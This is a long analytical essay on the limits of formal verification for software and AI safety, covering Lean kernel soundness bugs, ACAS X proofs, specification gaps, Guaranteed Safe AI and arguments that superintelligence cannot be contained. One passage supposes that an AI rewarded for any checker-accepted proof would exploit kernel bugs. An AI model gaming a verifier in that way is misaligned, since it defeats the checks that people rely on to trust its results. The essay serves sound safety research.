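| Compiler and runtime | The running program differs from the one in the proof. | Engineers use a verified compiler, or prove the machine code correct. |
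| Model of the processor and operating system | The real machine behaves differently. | Engineers test the model against the machine. |
| Physical hardware | A memory chip changes a stored value. | The machine detects and corrects such errors. |

The original seL4 proof covered C code, so it assumed the compiler was correct. A later proof extended the result to machine code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this assumption by working with machine code from the start, although they still rely on models of the processor and of Linux.

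*Who Watches the Watchers* shows that a verified program can still depend on flawed software. A theorem in Lean proves that one program compresses any data of less than a gigabyte and that another restores it exactly. A Claude agent then spent a weekend testing the two programs with fuzzers. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to then.

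The version of a program that is proved correct may also differ from the one people run. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two programs that check this evidence. The slow one is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it accepts only what the system's soundness theorem covers. The fast one, for daily use, is written in C++ and has no such proof, though both gave the same answer on every test. Anthropic also doesn't promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and check that they do.

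Even the message that a proof is valid can come from software outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed as a checked proof. The security firm had found a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of a text, and stresses that the kernel's logic was not at fault.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

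On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid proof that Lean accepted. Less than eight months earlier, Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that nonsense proofs from a language model don't matter, because the checker rejects them, and that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

With the help of AI, Kumar produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's proof had no missing parts, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that it also passed nanoda, an independently written checker.

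The proof exploited a flaw in how Lean's kernel checked certain definitions. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Some types have a "phantom" parameter, which their definition never uses. When a nested definition supplied a value for such a parameter, the kernel failed to check that value properly. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use this flaw to make the kernel accept a proof of "false" or of any other statement, including the claim that a faulty medical program is correct.

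Leonardo de Moura, who invented Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

Nanoda didn't have this bug. It had an unrelated one, which its developers have since fixed, and Kumar's proof exploited both.

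Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another such bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because exploiting it required a Lean file containing a malicious program that runs while Lean reads the file. It also didn't affect comparator, which people should use to check untrusted proofs, but Kumar's proof passed comparator too. The September release of Lean (2026) contains fixes for three soundness bugs that people found by using AI to attack the kernel, including Hulin's and the one that Kumar exploited.

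An honest mathematician is unlikely to find such bugs by accident, since exploiting them takes very peculiar definitions. An AI system might find them if its training rewards every proof that the checker accepts, because this also rewards proofs that exploit a bug.

Independent checkers protect against accidental errors better than against deliberate attacks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. If two checkers each accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply when somebody looks for a bug in each checker and combines them in one proof, as Kumar did, although every additional checker makes the attack harder.

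A checker that has itself been proved correct gives stronger protection. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this guarantee must rest on assumptions stronger than the logic being checked, and the checkers still need a working compiler and processor. The reviewers also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no programs, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with them. Con-leche took about three minutes, and nanoda, another checker, took about 28.

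Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is true of the reasoning, but no checker can verify that the theorem is the one people meant, so the reviewers had to confirm that separately.

### What cheaper proofs change

Kleppmann expects the choice of which software to verify to change as proofs take less work, and the 123 libraries suggest that this has begun. It also becomes more practical to keep a program verified as its code changes. With seL4, a change to the code could mean months of expert work on the proof. If an AI system can repair a bug and prove the new version correct together, developers can require a new proof with every change, much as many now rerun their tests. Kleppmann would also prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten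 code without one. That seems reasonable where the specification covers what matters, and reviewers would then focus on the specification instead of the program.

The undecidability theorems apply to AI provers as they do to any other program. Two problems in CLEVER show how hard it can be to prove a program correct. In one, the program must list the odd numbers in a Collatz sequence. The obvious program follows the sequence until it reaches 1, so it finishes for every input only if the Collatz conjecture is true. In the other, the program must find the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), which is always possible only if the sequence contains infinitely many primes. Both questions were open when Sosso and colleagues tested the agents, and nobody had noticed that these beginner's exercises depended on them. A better prover may settle both, but every sound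 prover will still fail to prove some correct programs correct, however little each attempt costs.

A lower price also doesn't help when nobody has written down the requirement to be proved. The fuzz tests gave Anthropic and Theorem a ready-made specification for crashes. No comparable set of tests exists for what a triage adviser must do for patients, so people would have to write that specification themselves.

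## Does a proof of correctness show that the decisions are right?

Suppose clinicians write a specification for a triage adviser, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it. The adviser's decisions are right only if the specification requires the right decisions and the proof's assumptions about patients, thermometers and nurses hold. No proof about the program establishes either condition, and computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much this matters.

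### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Officials doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers hadn't thought of. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm.

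Developers base a program and its specification on the same model, a simplified description of the relevant part of the world. A program that sets drug doses may treat absorption as proportional to the patient's weight and ignore almost everything else. Every model leaves things out, and these omissions may matter when the program acts on real patients. A proof shows only that the program matches its specification. If the model includes missiles but not the moon, the program and specification both omit the moon, and the proof can still succeed. Simulations have the same weakness because they also rely on a model. Smith would therefore replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

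James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable, general method of guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a chain of physical causes, and he held that no deduction can guarantee what a physical object will do.

A group of computer scientists replied that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer's premise also applies to everything else that engineers build. A bridge load calculation relies on a model of steel, and a hidden crack can invalidate it, but that is no reason to stop calculating. A formal proof also forces people to write down its assumptions, which others can then test. Smith accepts part of this, acknowledging that trying to prove a program correct often exposes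 mistakes. Some of Smith's complaint is about the word "correctness", since correctness is by definition relative to a specification.

A proof of correctness doesn't show how well its model fits the world, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. Most of the danger may come from a poor fit. In a column quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proving that programs meet their requirements addresses the smaller part of the problem.

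### What a verifier needs to know

A verifier needs formal descriptions of the system, its environment, and the property to check. Engineers could supply all three for Mainzer's network switch, but this is much harder for a car that brakes when a neural network recognises an obstacle in the camera image.

Nobody can list everything that such a car may meet, so its environment is partly unknown. Engineers can allow for this by assuming that other road users may do anything physically possible, but then a car in the next lane may swerve at any moment, and no braking system can be proved safe. If they assume instead that drivers stay in their lanes, a proof may succeed, but it applies only to roads where drivers do so. They can also use probabilities, which somebody has to estimate from past traffic. Even simple systems have this problem. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect the metal in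 waiting cars and often fail to detect bicycles.

The **property** is vague because a pedestrian is hard to define in pixel values. Developers usually supply labelled pictures, which define the right answer only for those pictures. They can avoid defining a pedestrian by specifying how the whole car must behave, for instance that it always stays two metres away from any object. From this they can work out which of the network's mistakes matter. Briefly missing a pedestrian 200 metres away may be harmless, but missing one 20 metres away is not. The proof then needs a model of how real objects produce camera images, so part of the difficulty moves to modelling the environment.

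The system is easier to describe, since engineers know every weight in a trained network, but the network's size makes the system hard to verify. Some systems also keep learning after release, and a proof about a system's weights no longer applies once they change.

### A proof about advice to pilots

Aircraft collision avoidance is about as favourable a case for a proof of correctness as one can find, because the property is clear and the motion of aircraft follows simple equations. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to advise pilots when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. (ACAS Xu, whose networks are used to test neural network verifiers, is the version for unmanned aircraft.) ACAS X advises only on vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It takes its advice from a huge table of scores, which an optimisation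 program computed by weighing the danger of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers to compare this table with a mathematical proof. The system is meant to avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can always prevent this, because the aircraft may already be too close, so the team asked in which situations a given piece of advice is safe.

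In their model, both aircraft fly in a straight line as seen from above, and only the pilot who receives the advice changes vertical speed. Suppose the intruder flies level. Let v be the pilot's current rate of climb, f the advised rate, and a the smallest acceleration with which a pilot complies. A pilot who does the bare minimum climbs

vt + ½at² feet in t seconds until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, and ft − (f − v)²/(2a) feet from then on.

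A pilot who climbs harder than the minimum required will be higher at every moment than one who makes the minimal climb. So if the minimal climb clears the intruder, every permitted response does.

For example, two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 500 feet per second. The advice to one of them is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, it gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The gap shrinks by about 2,780 feet in that time, so the advice is safe if the aircraft start more than about 3,280 feet apart. This assumes that the pilot reacts at once. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, and may accelerate downwards at a third of gravity during that time, the aircraft must start about 9,000 feet apart.

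The theorem covers any number of successive advisories. If each meets the safety condition when ACAS X issues it, and the pilot complies, a near mid-air collision never occurs. The team proved this in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The theorem has the same form as Hoare's, with a precondition, a program and a postcondition. The program is a loop in which the system picks safe advice, the pilot picks an acceleration, and the aircraft move according to differential equations.

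The safety condition refers to all future moments, which makes it easy to understand but slow to evaluate. The team therefore wrote a second formula without "for all" and proved it equivalent to the first. A computer can check this version with simple arithmetic. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same pair of formulas as a case study.

### What the comparison found

The table stores scores for 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, direction and previous advice. The team checked the table's advice for each combination and counted a counterexample if that advice failed the safety condition while some other advice would have passed. With a three-second delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the combinations.

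The other 97.7 per cent are not all safe, because they include points where no advice passes. The percentage also depends on which points one counts. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) again found about 15 billion counterexamples, but explain that this check covered only the roughly 196 billion points where the previous advice was "clear of conflict", which makes the share nearly 8 per cent.

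In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher. It is descending at 50 feet per second while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate, and the horizontal gap shrinks by 180 feet per second. If both keep to these rates, they cross heights well before they meet and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys gains another 155 feet and levels off. After 22 seconds the intruder has descended to 89 feet above the pilot's starting height, and the two aircraft pass about 66 feet apart. The developers traced the fault largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing and began improving them.

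The 2015 model assumed that the pilot would follow each piece of advice forever, so it rejected some advice that ACAS X would later have strengthened or reversed. The 2016 version accepts advice if later advice can still prevent the near-collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about delay and acceleration. These remaining cases are more worrying because the table's advice may leave no safe way to avoid a near-collision.

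The proof itself relies on several assumptions, and each excludes some real encounters.

| Assumption | An encounter that the proof doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| The pilot complies within a set time and with a minimum acceleration. | The pilot obeys air traffic control instead. |
| Both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course. | One of them turns. |
| The intruder keeps its vertical speed. | The intruder has a collision avoidance system and follows its advice. |
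| The system knows all positions and speeds exactly. | A sensor reports the wrong height. |
| There is only one intruder. | Three aircraft converge. |

The first assumption failed in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an air traffic controller and an older system, TCAS, gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller.

The comparison also leaves out some of what ACAS X does in flight, when it interpolates between the stored points and adjusts the scores, for example near the ground. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe their check of the table as a thorough test and not a verification. Their theorem is about safe regions of the sky, but they have not proved that ACAS X always stays inside them.

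Later work replaced one of the assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may change its vertical speed or direction, even in the way least helpful to the pilot. They prove that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision. The proof covers more kinds of intruder behaviour but gives a weaker guarantee, because the pilot has to choose the right manoeuvre. It also has to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because a pilot cannot be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft.

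### Can the same method make powerful AI safe?

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed to protect people from powerful AI with machine-checked proofs about critical software and hardware, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. David Dalrymple and colleagues generalised the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the AI system would not act on the world directly. Its outputs would first have to pass through an arrangement with three parts:

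- a world model, which predicts the effects of an output
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks the output against the specification, using the model.

Ammann's response addresses objections by Andrew Dickson and others. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, biology and human behaviour have no complete set of rules to prove things from. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed for such a simulation are also missing. Researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that rate would need more than a billion terabytes. Dickson also asks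 how a buyer could know that the machine they receive is the one in the proof.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is true of every system that stays below 50. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. A proof based on it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. Such a proof can also establish a limit on a probability, such as a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a cautious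 backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

This is a good answer to the demand for complete physics. ACAS X works in the same way, since its proof covers any compliant response by the pilot and nobody has to predict which one it will be. But when a proof has to allow for more possibilities, less advice passes. Jeannin and colleagues assumed a five-second delay, and when they raised the pilot's possible acceleration during it from almost nothing to half that of gravity, the number of points where no advice passed rose from 10.96 billion to 13.46 billion. People in general may respond in so many ways that almost nothing would pass. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

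A monitor also has to detect the deviation before it causes harm, and nobody can take back a persuasive message after people have read it.

Omohundro's reply to Dickson begins with the example of bridges. Engineers have design rules for bridges and know the limits within which the rules work. An AI system could design a bridge and supply a formal proof, which anyone could check, that the design follows the rules. Omohundro adds that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software or machines, because engineers can design new ones that are easy to verify. Both points are sound, but confidence in the bridge comes mainly from long experience with the rules. Where people have no such experience, as with the effects of a new kind of AI system on a society, a proof that a design follows the rules gives much less reason for confidence.

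The two sides are also partly talking about different properties. Proofs are most plausible for what a machine itself does, and become much harder for the consequences further away. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesizer's software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, because the software only has to compare strings of letters. To prove that the synthesizer never makes anything harmful, they would have to predict what unknown sequences do in living bodies. Similarly, engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but they could hardly prove that its ordinary requests won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database.

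### The British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up. The original plan had three technical areas: building mathematical tools, developing AI systems that use them, and trying out the results in applications.

In November 2025 ARIA announced a change of plan in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved so quickly that developing specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the second area as cancelled. According to the revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the first area is building an open-source toolkit with which large groups of AI agents can produce formally verified artifacts. ARIA explains in an update that the third area now concentrates on cybersecurity.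 It also reports that Dalrymple has become a technical adviser to the programme.

ARIA gives the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the world, as its reason for the new focus on cybersecurity. Still, the focus suits the method because much of the environment in cybersecurity is software, which engineers can describe exactly, although attackers also exploit people and hardware.

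*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) presents "vericoding", in which AI models write programs together with proofs. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. AI systems have become much better at proofs since then, so the main obstacles are now the world model and the specification.

### Can a specification ever be complete?

Smith shows how hard it is to write a complete specification even for a refrigerator. A buyer's contract might specify its temperature, volume, power consumption and price, and still allow a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, makes a terrible noise or flings projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The contract might also exclude a good refrigerator, because none can hold the specified temperature with a running toaster inside. Ordinary contracts rely on human readers to fill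 such gaps with common sense.

A repaired specification can still have gaps. Smith's other example is a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. For 14, it returns 1 and 14, which is correct but useless. If the specification then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

Legislators often leave terms in a law open to interpretation so that courts can consider cases that nobody foresaw. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A programmer can write "if x is a vehicle and x is in the park, x breaks the rule", and a solver can apply this once somebody has decided what counts as a vehicle. Defining a vehicle as "anything with wheels and a motor" settles every case in advance, but it would also ban electric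 wheelchairs. The "appropriate level" of accuracy in the European Union's AI Act is another open term, so any number that an engineer puts in its place is an interpretation.

A system can instead ask a person whether something is a vehicle and reason from the answer. The term then needs no fixed definition, but the proof depends on the person's judgement.

Duties can also conflict. Suppose a patient tells a doctor in confidence about a plan to attack a neighbour. The doctor has a duty to keep the secret and a duty to warn the neighbour. Write O(A) for "A is required". A simple logic of duties might have these two rules:

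- If A is required and A is impossible without B, then B is required.
- A and not-A are never both required.

Warning the neighbour requires breaking the secret, so O(warn) implies O(break the secret). This conflicts with O(keep the secret) under the second rule, so the specification is inconsistent and any decision follows from it.

As with the triage rules, a solver can find the conflict but not resolve it. Rule writers can rank the duties, much as Cedar ranks bans above permissions. But ten duties form 45 pairs, and the right order may depend on how serious and how likely the attack is. A rule such as "Warn if the danger is serious" contains another open term, "serious".

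People also disagree about what belongs in a specification. Smith asks whose intention counts when the public wants peace, the president wants a strong defence, and a technician receives an instruction about voltages. Ammann suggests that societies settle the safety criteria by collective deliberation. This could make the choice legitimate, but a parliament can fail to anticipate a problem, such as radar mistaking the moon for missiles, as easily as an engineer can.

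Even if a specification were complete, nobody could prove that it was. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open a critique of program verification with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question about an intuitive idea and its precise definition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" A formal proof that a specification matches what people want would need a formal statement of what they want, and the same question would arise about that statement. People can only examine a specification, try it on cases and see whether they object to the results.

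### Why this is not Gödel's incompleteness

Gödel's first theorem shows that arithmetic has no complete, listable set of axioms, but it does not explain why formal specifications leave out some values. The two kinds of incompleteness are independent. Gödel's theorem concerns a statement that can be written in a theory's language but that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A gap in a specification is a requirement that nobody has written down, sometimes because the language has no words for it.

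The triage rules need only linear arithmetic, in which every statement about age and temperature can be proved or disproved. But a specification in these terms omits chest pain. The theory has no symbol for chest pain, so "Patients with chest pain are urgent" can't be expressed in it, and this omission doesn't make the theory incomplete.

The opposite case is the triage program that searches for contradictions in set theory. Its specification, "apply the repaired rules to every patient", could in principle contain everything that matters, but ZF can't prove that the program meets it. Adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" makes the proof possible but doesn't help patients with chest pain. Adding a question about chest pain to the form does help them, and it requires no new mathematics.

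Gödel's method mechanically constructs an undecided statement from the axioms, whereas no known procedure finds the requirement that a group of clinicians forgot. His theorem also guarantees that every consistent, listable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, but no such theorem applies to lists of requirements in general. Two requirements fully specify sorting, for example. Nobody knows whether human values have a finite description of this kind, and Gödel's theorem doesn't answer the question.

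## Do recent impossibility proofs show that AI systems cannot be guaranteed safe?

Since 2016, several papers have used the theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Most of the theorems in these papers are correct, but drawing conclusions about real systems from them usually requires a further step, and that step often fails.

### Containing a superintelligence

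The best-known argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in 2021. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. The paper models it as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input. The function Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D would harm people, and Control(R, D) lets R run on D if and only if doing so wouldn't harm people.

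The proof works like the one about triage programs and Rice's theorem. For any Turing machine T and input I, we can write a program that first runs T on I and then does something that harms people. Running T can't harm anybody, because a Turing machine only writes on its tape. The program therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I, so an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, none exists for Harm, and therefore none exists for Control.

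This is correct, but Control is a very demanding form of containment, because it has to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. Someone who fears a superintelligence cares mainly about the blocking. The theorem does not rule out a controller that contains every program by blocking them all. It also does not rule out a controller that runs only programs with a valid proof of harmlessness, which is safe too, though it blocks some harmless programs.

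A result about all programs also doesn't automatically apply to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and that its language includes a harmful operation. If it runs arbitrary programs that can use this operation, then no algorithm can decide for every input whether harm will follow. But a machine that can run any program may still be limited in the actions it can take. For example, a computer with unlimited memory could run every program but have only two outputs, lamps marked "urgent" and "routine". Anyone can prove that it never lights a third lamp. The theorem's proof also separates computation from action when it treats the run of T as harmless.

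Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss isolation, objecting that it could mean giving up the enormous benefits of a superintelligence. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that even minimal communication can't be guaranteed safe. Both points may be right, but they concern usefulness and people's reactions to messages, which computability theory doesn't cover.

The paper also states that strict containment requires simulating the program. Hoare's proof about division is a counterexample to the general idea, since it covers infinitely many runs without simulating any of them. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification on the grounds that it works only for restricted programs, and they expect a superintelligence to use a Turing-complete language, one that can express any program. But seL4 is written in C, a general-purpose language, and its engineers only had to verify one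 program. A more serious problem is that the input is the state of the world, which nobody has described exactly. Smith described this modelling problem, which would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

To illustrate the difficulty, the paper mentions about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had yet proved to run for ever, and suggests that a superintelligence with arbitrarily many states would be harder to analyse. Researchers have since determined whether each five-state machine halts. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty, because most large programs, unlike those machines, were designed to be understandable.

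The paper's discussion makes a weaker claim than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use smartphones every day without proof that the phones are safe, and that computability theory can't determine whether a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense. They conclude only that there are limits to using one AI system to guarantee zero catastrophic risk from another.

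*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty such results and sorts them by cause. Some, like Turing's theorem, come from the limits of deduction. Others arise because limited data fit many explanations, because different internal causes produce the same observations, because desirable properties conflict, or because a computation takes too long. The survey marks several of the results as unproved or as valid only under narrow conditions. For example, one argument that humans can't control a superior AI would also show that people can't control themselves, so Brcic and Yampolskiy want a better definition of control.

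They conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI system 100 per cent safe, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. One of their reasons, that we don't know the axioms of the physical world, is good, because no proof about a program can rule out a broken sensor. Their other reason, the limits of deductive systems, is weaker, because the filter that changes "routine" to "urgent" for feverish patients has a one-line proof that holds without exception for the program. A probabilistic guarantee doesn't avoid the physical problem, because somebody has to estimate the probabilities from a model of the world.

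### Systems that always halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar theorem but draws a more constructive conclusion. It assumes that a program, called a judge, can determine whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A model is aligned if the judge approves all its outputs. No verifier can decide this for every model, because a model could run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

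They therefore propose building models that are aligned from the start. Engineers begin with a finite set of components verified to have the desired property and a set of operations that preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems from these, and every one will have the property. For example, each layer of a feed-forward network takes a fixed number of steps, so a network with any finite number of layers always stops.

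Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model produces word fragments one at a time until it produces an end marker, which may never come, so developers set a maximum length. An agent runs the language model inside another loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state. A later version of their paper appeared in Scientific Reports in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

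Even if triage programs always halt, no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever gives a wrong answer. To make this decidable, engineers also have to limit the length of the input. There are 2^L inputs of L bits, so a checker can in principle run the program on all of them. Melo and colleagues assume this limit when they discuss neural networks, but they later write as though guaranteed halting were enough to make other properties decidable.

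A program doesn't have to halt for engineers to prove something about it, either. A traffic light controller should run forever, and engineers can prove that it never shows green in both directions by showing that each step preserves this property.

Building a system from verified parts works only for properties that still hold when the parts are combined. Running times add up, but privacy may not be preserved. For example, a component that looks up people's addresses and another that posts text on a public page may each be harmless alone, but together they can publish somebody's address. Engineers therefore need a separate proof for each property and each way of joining the parts.

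Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that replaces every output the judge rejects with a default that the judge accepts. Like the temperature filter for triage programs, it works for any model that halts, but the whole difficulty is then in writing the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned, since the system may fail the check.

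### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt moves the problem without solving it. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A structure is a collection of items with relations between them, such as a company's employees and who manages whom.

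The proof turns runs of Turing machines into finite tables. For any machine M, we can write a statement F that describes a table with a row for each step of the run and a column for each square of the tape. F requires three things:

- The first row shows M's starting position.
- Each later row follows from the one before by M's instructions.
- Some row shows M in its halting state.

If M halts, a finite table of this kind exists. If M runs for ever, no finite table fits, so "not F" is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all statements true in every finite structure would eventually list "not F" for every machine that runs for ever. It would then confirm that every such machine never halts, which no algorithm can do.

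Gumbau Mezquita applies this to hardware and its environment. If each possible configuration is a finite structure, no algorithm can confirm every true claim of the form "this system is safe in all finite configurations". But the paper's Corollary 2 shows that safety is decidable for any one fixed configuration, because a computer can search it exhaustively. The objection to Melo and colleagues therefore applies only if a designer has to cover finite configurations with no upper limit on size.

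Most designers don't need a guarantee that covers every possible configuration. A company that sells twelve versions of a device has twelve configurations to check. Even the configurations with at most a terabyte of memory form a finite list, although it is too long for anyone to check item by item. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system needs the universal guarantee because it might turn itself into any configuration. But no real system can acquire unlimited memory, and its designers can forbid changes that would take it outside the range they have verified.

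Some designers need a proof without a size limit, such as for a communication protocol that should work with any number of participants. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can settle all such questions, but people can still prove individual statements. For example, they can prove by induction that every non-empty finite queue has a last person. This is true of a queue of one, and when another person joins at the back, that person is last.

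### The cost of checking one system

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that even a single finite system can take too long to check. The paper derives a "trilemma" in which no verifier can be at once sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time). It assumes that specifications for a self-improving agent need a logic that can describe repeated computations, and that checking them can be PSPACE-hard. Assuming also that P differs from PSPACE, it concludes that some specifications cannot be verified in sub-exponential time.

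This last step is invalid. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the two differ, PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For example, 2^√n eventually exceeds every polynomial, but for n = 10,000 it is 2^100, whereas 2^n is 2^10,000. The paper would need a stronger assumption to rule out algorithms with such intermediate running times.

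The trilemma depends only on the weaker claim that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so if P differs from PSPACE, it holds for verifiers that must handle every specification in the powerful logic. But engineers already accept this kind of trade-off when they use a type checker that rejects some harmless programs. Many useful specifications also don't need such a logic. For example, "Never return 'routine' for a patient at 39 degrees or above" only requires comparing numbers.

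PSPACE-hardness describes how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow over an unlimited range of cases, so it doesn't determine how hard it is to check one particular system against one specification. The paper's chess example mistakenly equates efficient supervision of play on an ordinary board with settling whether P equals PSPACE. An ordinary board has a finite number of positions, while the complexity classes apply to chess on ever larger boards.

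### Systems that modify themselves

The second half of the paper asks whether a safe system remains safe when it changes its own program. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program into its successor. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same thing, so do their successors.
- A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

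Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether Φ preserves a program's status depends only on what the program computes, and the last two assumptions ensure that Φ preserves it for some programs but not for others.

The theorem thus covers only modification rules that already make some safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that designers can avoid such rules by permitting only a small, fixed set of changes, though this somewhat limits self-improvement. For instance, if every successor of a triage program has to send its answers through the same temperature filter, they all satisfy the rule about patients at 39 degrees or above. Designers can also require a proof before each change, as a later section discusses.

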